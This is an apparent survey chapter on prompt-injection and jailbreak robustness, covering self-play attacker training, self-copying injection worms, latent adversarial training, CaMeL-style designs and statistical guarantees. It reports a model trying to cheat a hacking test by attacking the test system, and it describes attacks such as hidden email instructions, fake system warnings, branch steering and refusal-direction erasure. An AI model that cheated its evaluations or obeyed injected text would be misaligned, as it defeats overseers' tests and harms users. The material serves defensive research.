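When OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies, as RL-Hammer and PISmith had. To address this, OpenAI used many defenders with different strengths. In one experiment, it trained an attacker against nine defenders, then tried the attacks that had worked on one of them against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model. Unlike PIPETTE, this approach doesn't need a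 language model to decide what counts as a new strategy.

During training, the attacker's success rate fell whenever a defender learned to resist its current method, and rose again when the attacker found another. The attacker started with plain demands to ignore earlier instructions, and later wrote text that looked like the defender's reasoning, which the defender mistook for its own. A smaller controlled experiment provides direct evidence from language models that it helps if the attacker learns too. Defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust on held-out tests than those trained against an unchanging one, even when the unchanging attacker could test and revise its drafts.

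OpenAI trained the final version of GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI generated the attacks for training GPT-5.6 only after GPT-Red had finished training, so GPT-5.6 learned from a very capable attacker whose weights no longer changed in response to its opponent. Training against a fixed attacker is less demanding than the self-play that produced GPT-Red.

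### What GPT-5.6's results show

In OpenAI's copy of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Part of this advantage came from testing drafts on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test its attacks, and much better when it could. OpenAI notes that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

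The results for GPT-5.6 come from several tests, which differ in who wrote the attacks and whether the attacker could adapt them to GPT-5.6:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Adapted to GPT-5.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded | GPT-Red | Not stated |
| New attacks in the contest's scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded | GPT-Red | Yes |
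| Attacks imitating the model's reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 | A specialised OpenAI attacker | No |
| Injections from the original contest | None succeeded, after OpenAI corrected one grading error | People | No |

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-Red's own attacks rarely succeed, so GPT-5.6 has learned to beat the attacker that helped train it. The Go program that went through nine rounds of training could also beat the attacker it had trained against. The natural next step would be to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and measure how much its success rate rises, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

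OpenAI's held-out tests offer better evidence of generalisation. The company divided one set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded one dataset for each type of task from training, along with all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, but many attacks still succeeded. The true failure rates may be somewhat lower, because scoring errors can keep any model from reaching 100%.

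GPT-5.6 resisted all of the human attacks, which test whether it can resist a different attacker. But the contestants wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so the attacks were fixed. Meta-SecAlign had also resisted nearly all fixed attacks before an adaptive search broke it. The most useful missing test would have people or a model from outside OpenAI search for injections against GPT-5.6 itself.

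After training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. But GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways, so this training may not be the only reason for its robustness.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that, by its own measurements, the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in material the model reads. Cross (2026) argues in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the second figure matters more for agents. If it describes single, independent attempts, an attacker would need 24 tries for an even chance of success.

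OpenAI believes prompt injection may never be fully solved, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, and the GPT-Red paper calls robustness "far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about 80 years on a single processor) to search for jailbreaks that work on many different requests. It also brought in outside testers, and it continues to reproduce, fix and retest the jailbreaks that people report. This continued patching makes sense if OpenAI expects more attacks to exist.

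### Injections that copy themselves

A search can also miss attacks because nobody has given it the right goal. In June 2026, OpenAI extended GPT-Red's usual goals by also requiring the injection to make the agent repeat it somewhere other people or agents might read it. An attacker similar to GPT-Red, built on the small model GPT-5.4-mini, found ways to do this through email and files. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, found a way to do it through Slack.

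CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes the simplest case. A user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant. Hidden text in the email told the agent to reply in Spanish and quote the whole email at the end. The agent obeyed, so its reply carried the same hidden text to the recipient. In a more harmful case, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file.

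These attacks resemble computer worms, but OpenAI had not observed one spreading. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the published examples show one agent copying an injection rather than a chain of agents passing it on, and that OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations. The agents that failed used GPT-5.5 or research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, so the examples don't show that GPT-5.6 has the same weakness.

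OpenAI published its findings in September and described the attack type as new, but other researchers had already demonstrated the basic idea. Schneier's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* reproduces the abstract of a paper on Morris II, a worm made of prompts that copy themselves. In July, Willison's *AI Worming through Word* (2026) described Håkon Måløy's attack on Microsoft's Copilot, which could copy hidden instructions from one Word document into the next.

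OpenAI has made self-copying one of the goals GPT-Red pursues when it generates training attacks, and expects future models to resist it better because they will have been trained on such attacks. This may well work, but it is a patch for one goal that somebody had to think of. PIPETTE's dictionary wouldn't solve this problem either, because it rewards new ways to mislead an agent while the developer still lists what the attacker wants the agent to do.

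### Attacking the internal state

In *latent adversarial training*, the attacker changes the numbers that represent the text inside the model, not the text itself, so nobody has to write the attack. A jailbreak framed as fiction and another framed as a damaged historical document might both work by weakening the model's internal representation of harm, which this kind of attacker could change directly without either disguise.

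The idea developed from proposals by Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger in 2019. They worried about models that behave well in every test but badly in some rare situation that testers can't create. For instance, a model might misbehave only when it is given the factors of a huge number that nobody knows how to factor. Ordinary adversarial training can't produce that input. In *relaxed adversarial training*, the attacker only has to describe the situation, and an overseer estimates from the model's internal workings how it would behave. Hubinger proposed multiplying the chance that the situation arises by the chance that the model behaves unacceptably in it, and training the model to make the result small. This requires a way to predict a model's behaviour from its internal state, which researchers did not have.

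Stephen Casper and colleagues tested a more practical version in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). They kept the min-max formula but moved the attacker's change $\delta$ inside the network:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The earlier layers, $f_\theta$, turn the input $x$ into an internal state. The attacker adds $\delta$ to that state, and the remaining layers, $g_\theta$, produce the output. Because the internal state consists of numbers rather than words, the attacker can use gradients as easily as with images.

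Casper's team tested the method on image classifiers and language models, using planted backdoors and types of attack that the training had not included. It usually made the models more robust to these failures than ordinary adversarial training did, and they performed better on normal data. Because the training included no examples of the failures, this is evidence that the robustness generalises.

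Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues (2024) extended the method to specific kinds of harm. Their attacker changes the model's internal state to make a chosen harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to give a safe answer anyway. The developer must supply examples of harmful answers but not of attacks that produce them. The extended method protected models against jailbreaks better than an earlier form of adversarial training that searched for attack text, and used far less computation. It also helped remove planted backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, and made unlearned knowledge harder to restore. Ordinary safety training had done poorly on similar tests of backdoors and unlearning, so these results suggest that the extended method changes the model more deeply.

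The weak point is the bound $\varepsilon$. If a model behaves safely under every allowed change, it also resists any text whose effect on the internal state stays within the bound. But nobody knows how to choose a bound that covers all the texts an attacker might write. A small bound misses some of them, while a large one forces the model to resist internal states that no text could produce, which may weaken its useful abilities. The attacker's search can also miss the worst change, as it can with images.

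Later tests found attacks that the training didn't cover. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) examined several defences, including latent adversarial training. Automated single-message attacks had rarely worked against these defences, but people attacking over several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Similar problems appeared when the attacker changed the model's internal state. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studied an attack that uses access to the weights to find a direction in that state associated with refusing, and then erases it. Llama-2-7B with latent adversarial training resisted the attack better than other versions of the model when the researchers calculated the direction from a different model. But when they calculated it from the defended model itself, the attack worked better than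 it did on versions with ordinary safety training. Latent adversarial training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, which made it easier to erase.

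## Removing a class by design

After retraining a model, a developer can only test it by attacking it again. Software engineers have sometimes done better by changing a system so that a whole class of flaws can't occur. One of the best-documented cases is memory safety in Android, Google's phone operating system.

### What a memory error is

A running program stores data in numbered memory cells and finds it using *pointers*, which are cell numbers. In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems, a program can read or write wherever a pointer leads, even if that is the wrong place. Suppose a program reserves 16 cells for a name and a visitor sends 20 characters. The last four overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which is called a *buffer overflow*. If the overwritten value determines which code runs next, the visitor may be able to take over the program. FreeType's mistake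 with image sizes led to a buffer overflow. In a *use-after-free* error, once common in Chrome, the program follows a pointer to released memory that may now hold something else.

A *memory-safe language* makes such errors impossible in ordinary code. In Rust, which Android's developers now use for much of their new code, every list has a known length. If a program tries to write a 17th character into 16 cells, a check stops it. The visitor can crash the program but can't overwrite anything. Rust prevents use-after-free errors through its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. The compiler works out how long each piece of data will exist and rejects any code in which a pointer could outlast the data it points to.

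Memory tagging makes many attacks on existing C and C++ code unreliable, but it doesn't rule them out as a safe language does. On Arm processors that support it, each small block of memory and each pointer has a tag. If the two don't match, the processor stops the program. A released block gets a new tag so that old pointers no longer match. David C cites tagging as a repair that deals with the problem at its root. But there are only 16 possible tags, so if the new tag is random, an old pointer will still match about one time in 16.

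### Android's record

Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, when its developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) puts the share at 24% for 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts it below 20% for 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, to an estimated 36 in 2024, so the share didn't shrink only because other flaws became more common.

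Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. The number of flaws fell anyway because most of them were in new code. In Google's model, flaws disappear exponentially as people find and fix them. If a flaw survives for $\lambda$ years on average, the fraction still present after $t$ years is

$$e^{-t/\lambda}$$

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, five-year-old code has $e^{2}\approx7.4$ times fewer flaws per line than new code. Longer lifetimes from a study of open-source software give a factor of 3.4. Android's developers therefore left most of the old code alone and added fewer new flaws. In Google's simulation, this reduced the number of flaws even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing. However, the model is based on flaws that people have found, so better search tools could still find more in old code.

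Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The Rust estimate is rough because it is based on one flaw, and people have had less time to search that code. But even if it contained ten more flaws, its rate would be about 450 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

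Using Rust also didn't slow the developers down. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

### Conditions for removing a class

Rust and the parameterised query work for similar reasons, which suggest three conditions for removing a class:

1. Engineers can state exactly what counts as a violation. Writing to the 17th of 16 cells is an error, whoever sent the text and whatever they wanted.
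2. One mechanism checks every path. Rust's compiler examines all the code in a program, whereas Chrome's defence against page scripts covers only the operations that its engineers have identified.
3. Developers can't easily bypass the mechanism. A Rust programmer who needs to do something the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware directly, must put that code in a block marked `unsafe`, where reviewers can find it.

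Security engineers have long known similar rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces them to James Anderson's 1972 report on the *reference monitor*, a component that controls access in a computer system. The monitor has to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

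Some flaws remain even when a mechanism meets these conditions. About 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If unsafe Rust were as error-prone as Android's C and C++ code, those lines would contain about 200 memory flaws. The one near-miss in Android's Rust was in unsafe code in an image-reading library, but attackers could not have exploited it because Android's memory allocator had placed off-limits areas around the data.

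The old C and C++ code also remains. Memory safety does not prevent logic errors either. Rust's compiler will accept a banking program that shows one customer's balance to another, as long as every memory access is valid. More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory errors.

### The NCSC's argument about prompt injection

Prompt injection seems like a candidate for the same treatment, since it also mixes commands with text from strangers. In December 2025, David C argued for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that it differs in a crucial way:

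1. SQL injection and buffer overflows let an attacker supply data that a system then runs as instructions.
2. Engineers can repair these flaws because the system handles instructions and data differently. A database carries out an instruction, but only stores data or uses it in a query. The repair has to keep the two apart.
3. A language model handles all text in the same way. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token.
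4. Attempts to detect injections, mark the data or train the model to ignore instructions in it therefore add a distinction that the model doesn't inherently make.

David C concludes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

The argument doesn't rule out a model learning the distinction. A system that predicts one token at a time can still learn to treat a stranger's email differently from its user's request, and GPT-5.6's test results suggest it has partly done so. A system also doesn't need a boundary from the start. Ordinary computer memory holds instructions and data in the same kind of cell, and engineers later added hardware that won't run cells marked as data.

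The argument is much stronger as a claim about guarantees. Nobody can check how a trained model will behave on every input. The boundary between data and instructions is also harder to define for a model than for a database. A database can store a customer's name without interpreting it, but a model has to interpret an email to answer it. The email's content should affect the answer, but the model should not follow instructions in the email, and no one has stated exactly how to separate the two.

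David C suggests thinking of the model as a *confused deputy*, a program with special privileges that someone without them can trick into using those privileges on their behalf. One design rule is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do nothing that the stranger couldn't. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the person who proposed one solution admitted that it would "massively limit" what agents can do. David C says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

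### Training the boundary into the model

Many developers have tried to teach models the distinction anyway. One method, the *instruction hierarchy*, trains a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in an email or on a web page. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which existing attacks still had success scores of 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 against GPT-4o-mini, which relied on such a hierarchy. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign instead use a separate channel for data, but adaptive attacks broke both.

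Recent results don't support the general claim, made in *AgentSys* (2026), that models become more susceptible to injections as they get better at reasoning and following instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same fixed attacks on several models without an added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and in none of 949 cases against the newer GPT-5.5.

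Resisting fixed attacks does not amount to having a security boundary. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

### CaMeL on one email task

Another reply to the NCSC's argument is to accept that attackers can fool the model and limit what a fooled model can do. David C himself recommends such safeguards. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

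Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL turns the request into a short program, simplified here:

`email = get_last_email()`

`address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", email)`

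`send_email(recipient=address, body="Remember our meeting tomorrow")`

Suppose an attacker sent that latest email. It contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox and to give the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL deals with it as follows:

1. A *privileged model* reads the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes the program. It never sees the email, so the hidden text can't add a step.
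2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. A *quarantined model* reads the email to find the address. It may obey the hidden text, but it has no tools, so it can't forward the inbox. It can only return something in the form of an email address, which could be the attacker's.
4. The interpreter stores this address without showing it to the privileged model. It also records that the address came from the email.
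5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that allows only trusted recipients. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

In 2023, Willison proposed using two models. With that separation alone, the assistant would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL's labels and policy checks address this weakness.

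CaMeL comes close to meeting the conditions for removing a class, because every tool call goes through the interpreter, which checks where each value came from and doesn't have to judge whether the email is malicious. The model is as easy to fool as before, but an attacker can no longer use it to choose the agent's actions.

### Results and costs

With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues report that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, though CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

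Other tests suggest that the loss in task performance can be much larger. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues left those checks off and tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL still lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The loss may be smaller for those two because more capable models are better at writing a complete program before seeing any data.

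Some tasks are hard to plan in advance, however capable the model is. An agent buying something online may find an instruction on the checkout page to log in first. This instruction comes from a third party, but it is helpful. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such changes, and CaMeL's completion rate dropped severely.

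CaMeL can also be slow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that checking ten emails can take more than ten seconds, though reusing earlier plans and replacing some model calls with ordinary software can cut the delay by up to half. The interpreter may also block a plan only at its last step, which wastes the work already done. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks every path through the plan's code before it runs. For example, it can reject a plan that disconnects a company computer without first getting approval, and the privileged model can then revise the plan. The check simplifies how loops behave, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

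### Attacks that CaMeL doesn't stop

CaMeL's guarantee covers actions, so it doesn't stop an injection that only changes text. If a user asks for a summary of a report, an attacker who wrote part of the report can make the summary misleading. CaMeL's design goals explicitly exclude such attacks.

An attacker can also influence which of the planned actions an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their programs need branches for the different things the screen might show. In *branch steering*, the attacker displays something misleading, such as a fake button, so that the agent takes a dangerous branch already in its program.

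The labels can be wrong from the start. CaMeL trusts whatever the user enters, including text copied from an attacker's website. When a policy leaves the decision to the user, the protection also depends on their attention. Willison worries that people who have to approve many actions will start approving all of them.

Even when data is labeled correctly, the label can fail to carry over to values that depend on that data. Garby and colleagues describe a program that starts with two flags set to true. If the user's bank balance is high, the program clears the first flag. If the first flag is still set, it clears the second. When the balance is high, the program therefore skips the line that would clear the second flag, so the interpreter never labels that flag as secret. Yet anyone who sees that the second flag is still set can tell that the balance is high. CaMeL can also leak a secret by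 rerunning a program after blocking it, because whether each attempt succeeds can reveal one more bit.

An outside attacker normally can't write CaMeL's program, so the flag leak would be hard to exploit on purpose. But it shows that an interpreter can leave open a path that its designers thought they had covered. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved its main security properties with the proof checker Lean. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs.

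Most tests of these defences use fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds similar tools, ran an adaptive test of Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a list of permissions. Progent reduced a standard attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the researchers tried only one handwritten attack design on a small model. Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1%.

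### When agents instruct other agents

Several agents can each run CaMeL and still be unsafe together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague named Julie. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

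The database agent and the coordinator followed their original programs, because their privileged models never saw the planted text. But the coordinator's program then built its request to the messaging agent by joining pieces of text:

`"Send this summary to Julie via Slack: " + summary`

The messaging agent treated the whole line as a request from its user. Its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

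This repeats the web form's mistake, with a language model in place of the database, and the repair is similar. Peters-Gill and colleagues split messages between agents into one part for the instruction and one for values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's program can use the values, but its privileged model never reads them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with the repair. On AssetOpsBench, the repair lowered the attack success rate by a further 3.2 points on average. Attacks rarely succeeded against agents running CaMeL separately in these tests, but the researchers prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may request, any such team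 with access to untrusted data can fail in this way.

### Design patterns for narrower agents

CaMeL is one of several ways to keep untrusted text from influencing an agent's decisions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six. All follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

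| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the wrong action from the list by changing the user's prompt |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads outside data | Change what those actions contain, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the model misjudge the attacker's own document |
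| Dual model | The model that plans can use outside data but not read it | Change the data, such as the address for a message |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the prompt was removed |

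Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs. They expect that planning ahead would rarely limit an email assistant, because strangers' emails shouldn't determine which actions it takes. In Li and colleagues' shopping tasks, however, an agent may have to follow a website's instructions to finish. Even the email assistant would not be completely safe, because a hidden instruction could make it encode private information in a reply using characters the user can't see.

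A short list of permitted actions helps only if an attacker can't misuse them. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), the security researcher Ariel Fogel describes attacks that such lists made easier because the commands the attacker needed were already approved.

### Why jailbreaks have no known boundary

Narisetty and colleagues distinguish failures of authorisation, in which an agent does something harmful, from failures of content, in which a chatbot says something harmful. CaMeL can prevent many failures of authorisation by checking only where a value came from. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, whose requests the model is supposed to follow, so the source of a request doesn't reveal whether the answer would be harmful.

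A company that runs its own model could still check every answer before the user sees it, so a single mechanism could cover every path. But the company lacks an exact definition of a violation. The chemical procedure in the jailbreak framed as a novel might also appear in a safety manual. Whether explaining it does harm depends on how much detail the answer gives, what the reader already knows and what they intend to do. A user could also ask for the steps in separate conversations, where each answer looks harmless.

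Simple rules work only for simple cases. A program can block any answer that contains a particular password, but a user can get around the block by asking the model to spell the password backwards. To catch every rewording, the check has to be based on what the answer means. Developers usually give that job to another model, which attackers can also try to fool.

A developer can remove a class of vulnerabilities by not letting the model write freely. A furniture shop's chatbot that only chooses among prepared replies can't explain how to commit a crime, whatever a customer types. This approach doesn't suit a general assistant, which is useful because it can write things nobody prepared.

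Agents that write for their users have the same difficulty. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a system that checks the requests an agent sends to websites and tools. The paper leaves open how COBRA could check the meaning of free-form text inside an otherwise valid request. For example, COBRA might confirm that the agent is allowed to post a message without being able to tell whether the message is harmful.

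## What robustness guarantees are realistic

People call an AI system robust on the basis of four assurances, which rest on different assumptions: the model resists every injected instruction, the system built on it can never take a certain action, few attacks fooled the model in a test, or experts took a long time to break it. A developer who can't give the first assurance may still be able to give the second, for example by showing that an email assistant can never send money.

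| Assurance | What it promises | Who can rely on it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical certificate | No change up to a stated size alters the answer | Anyone whose attacker can make only such changes | The attack stays within the stated size |
| Statistical bound | Failures occur at no more than a stated rate | People facing failures that nobody searches for | Future inputs resemble the tested ones |
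| Cost estimate | Finding a working attack takes about a stated effort | Developers facing attackers with less time, skill or money | Nobody shares a working attack, and attack tools don't improve |
| Limit on actions | The system never does certain things, even if the model obeys the attacker | The system's owner and users | The rules are right and the software that enforces them has no gaps |

### Certificates against small changes

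*Randomised smoothing* turns an ordinary image classifier into one whose answers come with a proof. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and runs the ordinary classifier $f$ on all of them. The smoothed classifier $g$ gives the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. Suppose $f$ gives the most common label with probability at least $p_A$, and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ then gives the same answer after any change whose Euclidean size is below

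$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ gives the point on the standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is about 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is about −2.33, so $R\approx0.25\times4.65\approx1.16$ when pixel values run from 0 to 1. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, a change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by about 25 each, or a thousand by about 8 each.

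The proof works because an attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds still overlap. In this example, after a change of size $d$, the original label's share of the copies is at least $\Phi(2.33-d/\sigma)$. This minimum is 91% for a change of 0.5, 63% for a change of 1.0, and 50% for a change of 1.16. Beyond 1.16, another label could win. The proof assumes nothing about how $f$ works, and no larger radius can be proved from the two probabilities alone.

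The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a certified answer can still be wrong. It also applies only to Euclidean distance. A CIFAR-10 picture with a radius of 1.16 is certified against changes of up to 5 in every color value, but not against the usual limit of 8. An ImageNet picture at a common resolution contains about 150,000 color values, and changing each by 2 would put it far outside the radius.

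On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 67% to 44%. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the figure for a radius of 0.5 to 71% by running a separate noise-removing model before the classifier. That still left 29% of pictures without a correct certified answer against changes people can barely see.

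Language models have no useful equivalent for jailbreaks, because text lacks a natural limit on the size of a change.

### Provable repair

Developers can also prove that a patch works for all inputs close to a particular one. *ADVREPAIR* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) starts with a classifier and a few pictures for which an attack succeeded. It defines a region around each original picture that contains every version whose pixels differ by at most a set amount. It then trains a small extra network, the patch, and adds its output to the classifier's for pictures in the region.

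A verification program calculates an upper bound on how far any wrong label could outscore the right one anywhere in the region. Training lowers this bound. Once it is below zero for every wrong label, the repaired classifier labels every picture in the region correctly. If the program can't prove this for the whole region, it splits the region in two and tries each half. After a fixed number of rounds it stops, and may return a repair without a guarantee.

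The result is stronger than that of the usual retraining on attacks, because it covers every attack in the region, including ones nobody has tried. But the proof applies only within that region. For other pictures, the method picks a patch by a rule of thumb, which may make the classifier more robust but doesn't guarantee it. Proving robustness for every picture a camera might take would require far too many regions.

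### What a clean test rules out

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent random attempts to break a model, and all of them fail. The true success rate $p$ may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.003$$

If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to break a system and all of them fail, they can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 0.3% per attempt. But at that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Both results come from the same equation, so a test with no successes, whatever its size, can't rule out a 95% chance of success for an attacker who tries as often as the testers did. To show with the same confidence that 1,000 attempts have at most a 1% chance of producing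 a success, the testers would need about 300,000 failed attempts.

Even this weak guarantee holds only if the attacker's attempts come from the same distribution as the tests. Imagine a model that fails only on requests in one rare language, but fails on all of them. If one test prompt in 10,000 is in that language, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. An attacker who suspects that rare languages are a weak point may need only a few attempts to find it.

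Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, since nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network. The statistics are sound here because the defender's program draws the noise and the attacker can't influence it. If 1,000 noisy copies of an input all get the same label, then $p_A$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence.

Statistical bounds also suit failures that nobody is trying to cause. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes replaying recent ChatGPT conversations with the new model writing the last answer. From this, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its rules on harassment. Because the sample came from real use, the estimate should be roughly right for ordinary users as long as they keep asking similar things, but it doesn't apply to someone who spends a week looking for a jailbreak.

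An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810 prompt injections that the security company Gray Swan selected from its public contests. The estimated chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6% per attempt. But the average would also be 8.5% if attacks always succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest. An attacker who knew which scenarios were vulnerable would then need only one attempt. The contests took place months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted these attacks to it.

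OpenAI revised the same document six days after publishing it to stress that the absence of failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. In one test, it gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and left a way to cheat by attacking the test system itself. GPT‑5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to cheat this way in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI notes that the test covered only two planted targets, so it is limited evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere.

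### How long experts need

Even if attackers will eventually find an attack that works, a developer can measure how much work it takes them. Most of these measurements concern *universal jailbreaks*, which work for many different harmful requests without being redesigned for each. Serious misuse usually takes many steps. If each step independently had a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker would have only a 0.5% chance of completing 50 steps in a row. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because an attack that works for the first step will probably work for the rest.

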